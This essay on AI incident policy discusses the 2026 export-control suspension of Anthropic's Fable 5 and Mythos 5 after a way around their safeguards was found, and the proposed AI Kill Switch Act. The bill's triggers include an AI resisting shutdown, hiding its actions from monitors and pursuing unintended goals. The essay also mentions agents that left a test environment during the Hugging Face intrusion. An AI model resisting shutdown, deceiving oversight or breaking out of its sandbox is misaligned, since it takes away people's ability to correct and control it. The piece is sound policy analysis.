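Officials should ask people early on to keep their records, because asking takes little effort and automatic deletion could otherwise destroy the evidence that would show what happened. They could reasonably skip a step when the possible harm is large enough. If a credible caller said that an agent was interfering with a hospital's ventilators, officials should ask the developer to stop the agent without waiting for a second witness.

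### The powers that officials have now

American officials can already demand information from developers. According to CBS News, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents. State attorneys general have similar powers, and Alabama's attorney general used them after the Hugging Face intrusion. Such demands can establish what happened, but they take weeks, and the companies can contest them.

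The most forceful response to a warning so far was much faster. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors and compute providers, found a way around some of the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Fable 5. Amazon told Anthropic first, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). On 12 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about the workaround. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, Fortune (2026) reports.

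At 5:21 that afternoon the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, within 90 minutes. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to the Harvard Law Review, the letter was an "is informed" notice under the export control rules. The department can use such a notice to require an export licence immediately, without public consultation. The letter was the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal basis plausible but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

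The two sides disagree about what came before the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. According to an earlier Fortune article, senior officials said they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all already known, and it says other public models could find them too.

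Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, as saying that the response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic had given her the report, but she is one of the few outsiders known to have read it. On the public evidence, officials had a single signal about a weakness and no sign that anyone had used it to do harm, yet they took nearly the strongest step they could. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and a weekend of further tests by its own specialists might have settled much of the argument.

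About two weeks later, the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it later withdrew the controls altogether. Both models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

Officials issued the order within a day of the phone call, so the American government can act fast. But the caller was the head of Amazon, and a water company in Ohio doesn't have the same access to the Treasury secretary. A public desk with written rules would give the water company a better chance of reaching officials, and a developer in Anthropic's position a better chance of seeing the evidence.

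### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would replace that improvised power with a written one. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director and consulting the Commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after any of these "covered incidents":

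- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, which would help investigators. It could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

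These triggers are much broader than those in California's SB 53, but the Secretary could use the power only after determining that an incident "has occurred". That condition is sensible for a shutdown, but the bill offers no weaker order, such as a 72-hour pause, for a credible suspicion. The Secretary would have to consider requiring companies to build graduated controls for cases where there is "evidence of a credible risk", but that provision concerns what the companies' systems must be able to do. Officials with only one alarm could investigate and issue subpoenas, and would otherwise have to rely on persuasion.

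The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers only systems that a company offers to others and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the testing exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment" and agents inside another company's servers had plainly left it. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion does apply. The agent in the Medicare portal ran on an internal model, so the bill probably wouldn't cover that incident either.

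A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. A needless shutdown could last a week before the request was resolved. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no expiry date for orders.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January, but that looks unlikely because it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. He will join the leadership of the new Democratic majority in January, so he would be well placed to reintroduce it.

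### The case against acting on unconfirmed reports

Anthropic's objection to the June order applies to any government that acts on weak evidence. The company said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and that developers could release almost nothing if officials withdrew every model with a narrow weakness. Hospitals and power companies increasingly depend on these systems, so an abrupt shutdown could cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

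False signals are also a danger. If one anonymous message could halt a product, competitors and foreign intelligence services would have a strong reason to send one. Officials could also use a weak report as an excuse to punish a company they already disliked. When the June order came, Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, which made the denial less convincing. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes foreign governments' growing unease about Washington's control over models used worldwide.

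Heavy-handed responses could also discourage warnings. A cloud company or researcher who wants a developer to fix a flaw may keep quiet if reporting it would probably lead to a global shutdown within hours.

These are strong arguments against shutting down a model on one report, but they hardly apply to a phone call, a request to keep records or a voluntary pause of one test. Waiting for confirmation is also risky, because the incident will usually be over before the government acts. For example, nobody established whose agents had been inside Hugging Face until a week after the agents had left.

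Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. The disagreement is therefore mainly about safeguards, and several would be easy to write into law. The law could require officials to show the developer their evidence when they issue an order, with the source's identity removed. An order based on unconfirmed signals could lapse after 72 hours unless an official outside the desk renewed it in writing. The desk could also publish each year how many of its alarms turned out to be false and what it did about each one. Most people would probably find it acceptable if the desk had called 200 companies over false alarms and halted one job by mistake, but if it had shut down three popular models by mistake, Congress would have good reason to take the power away.
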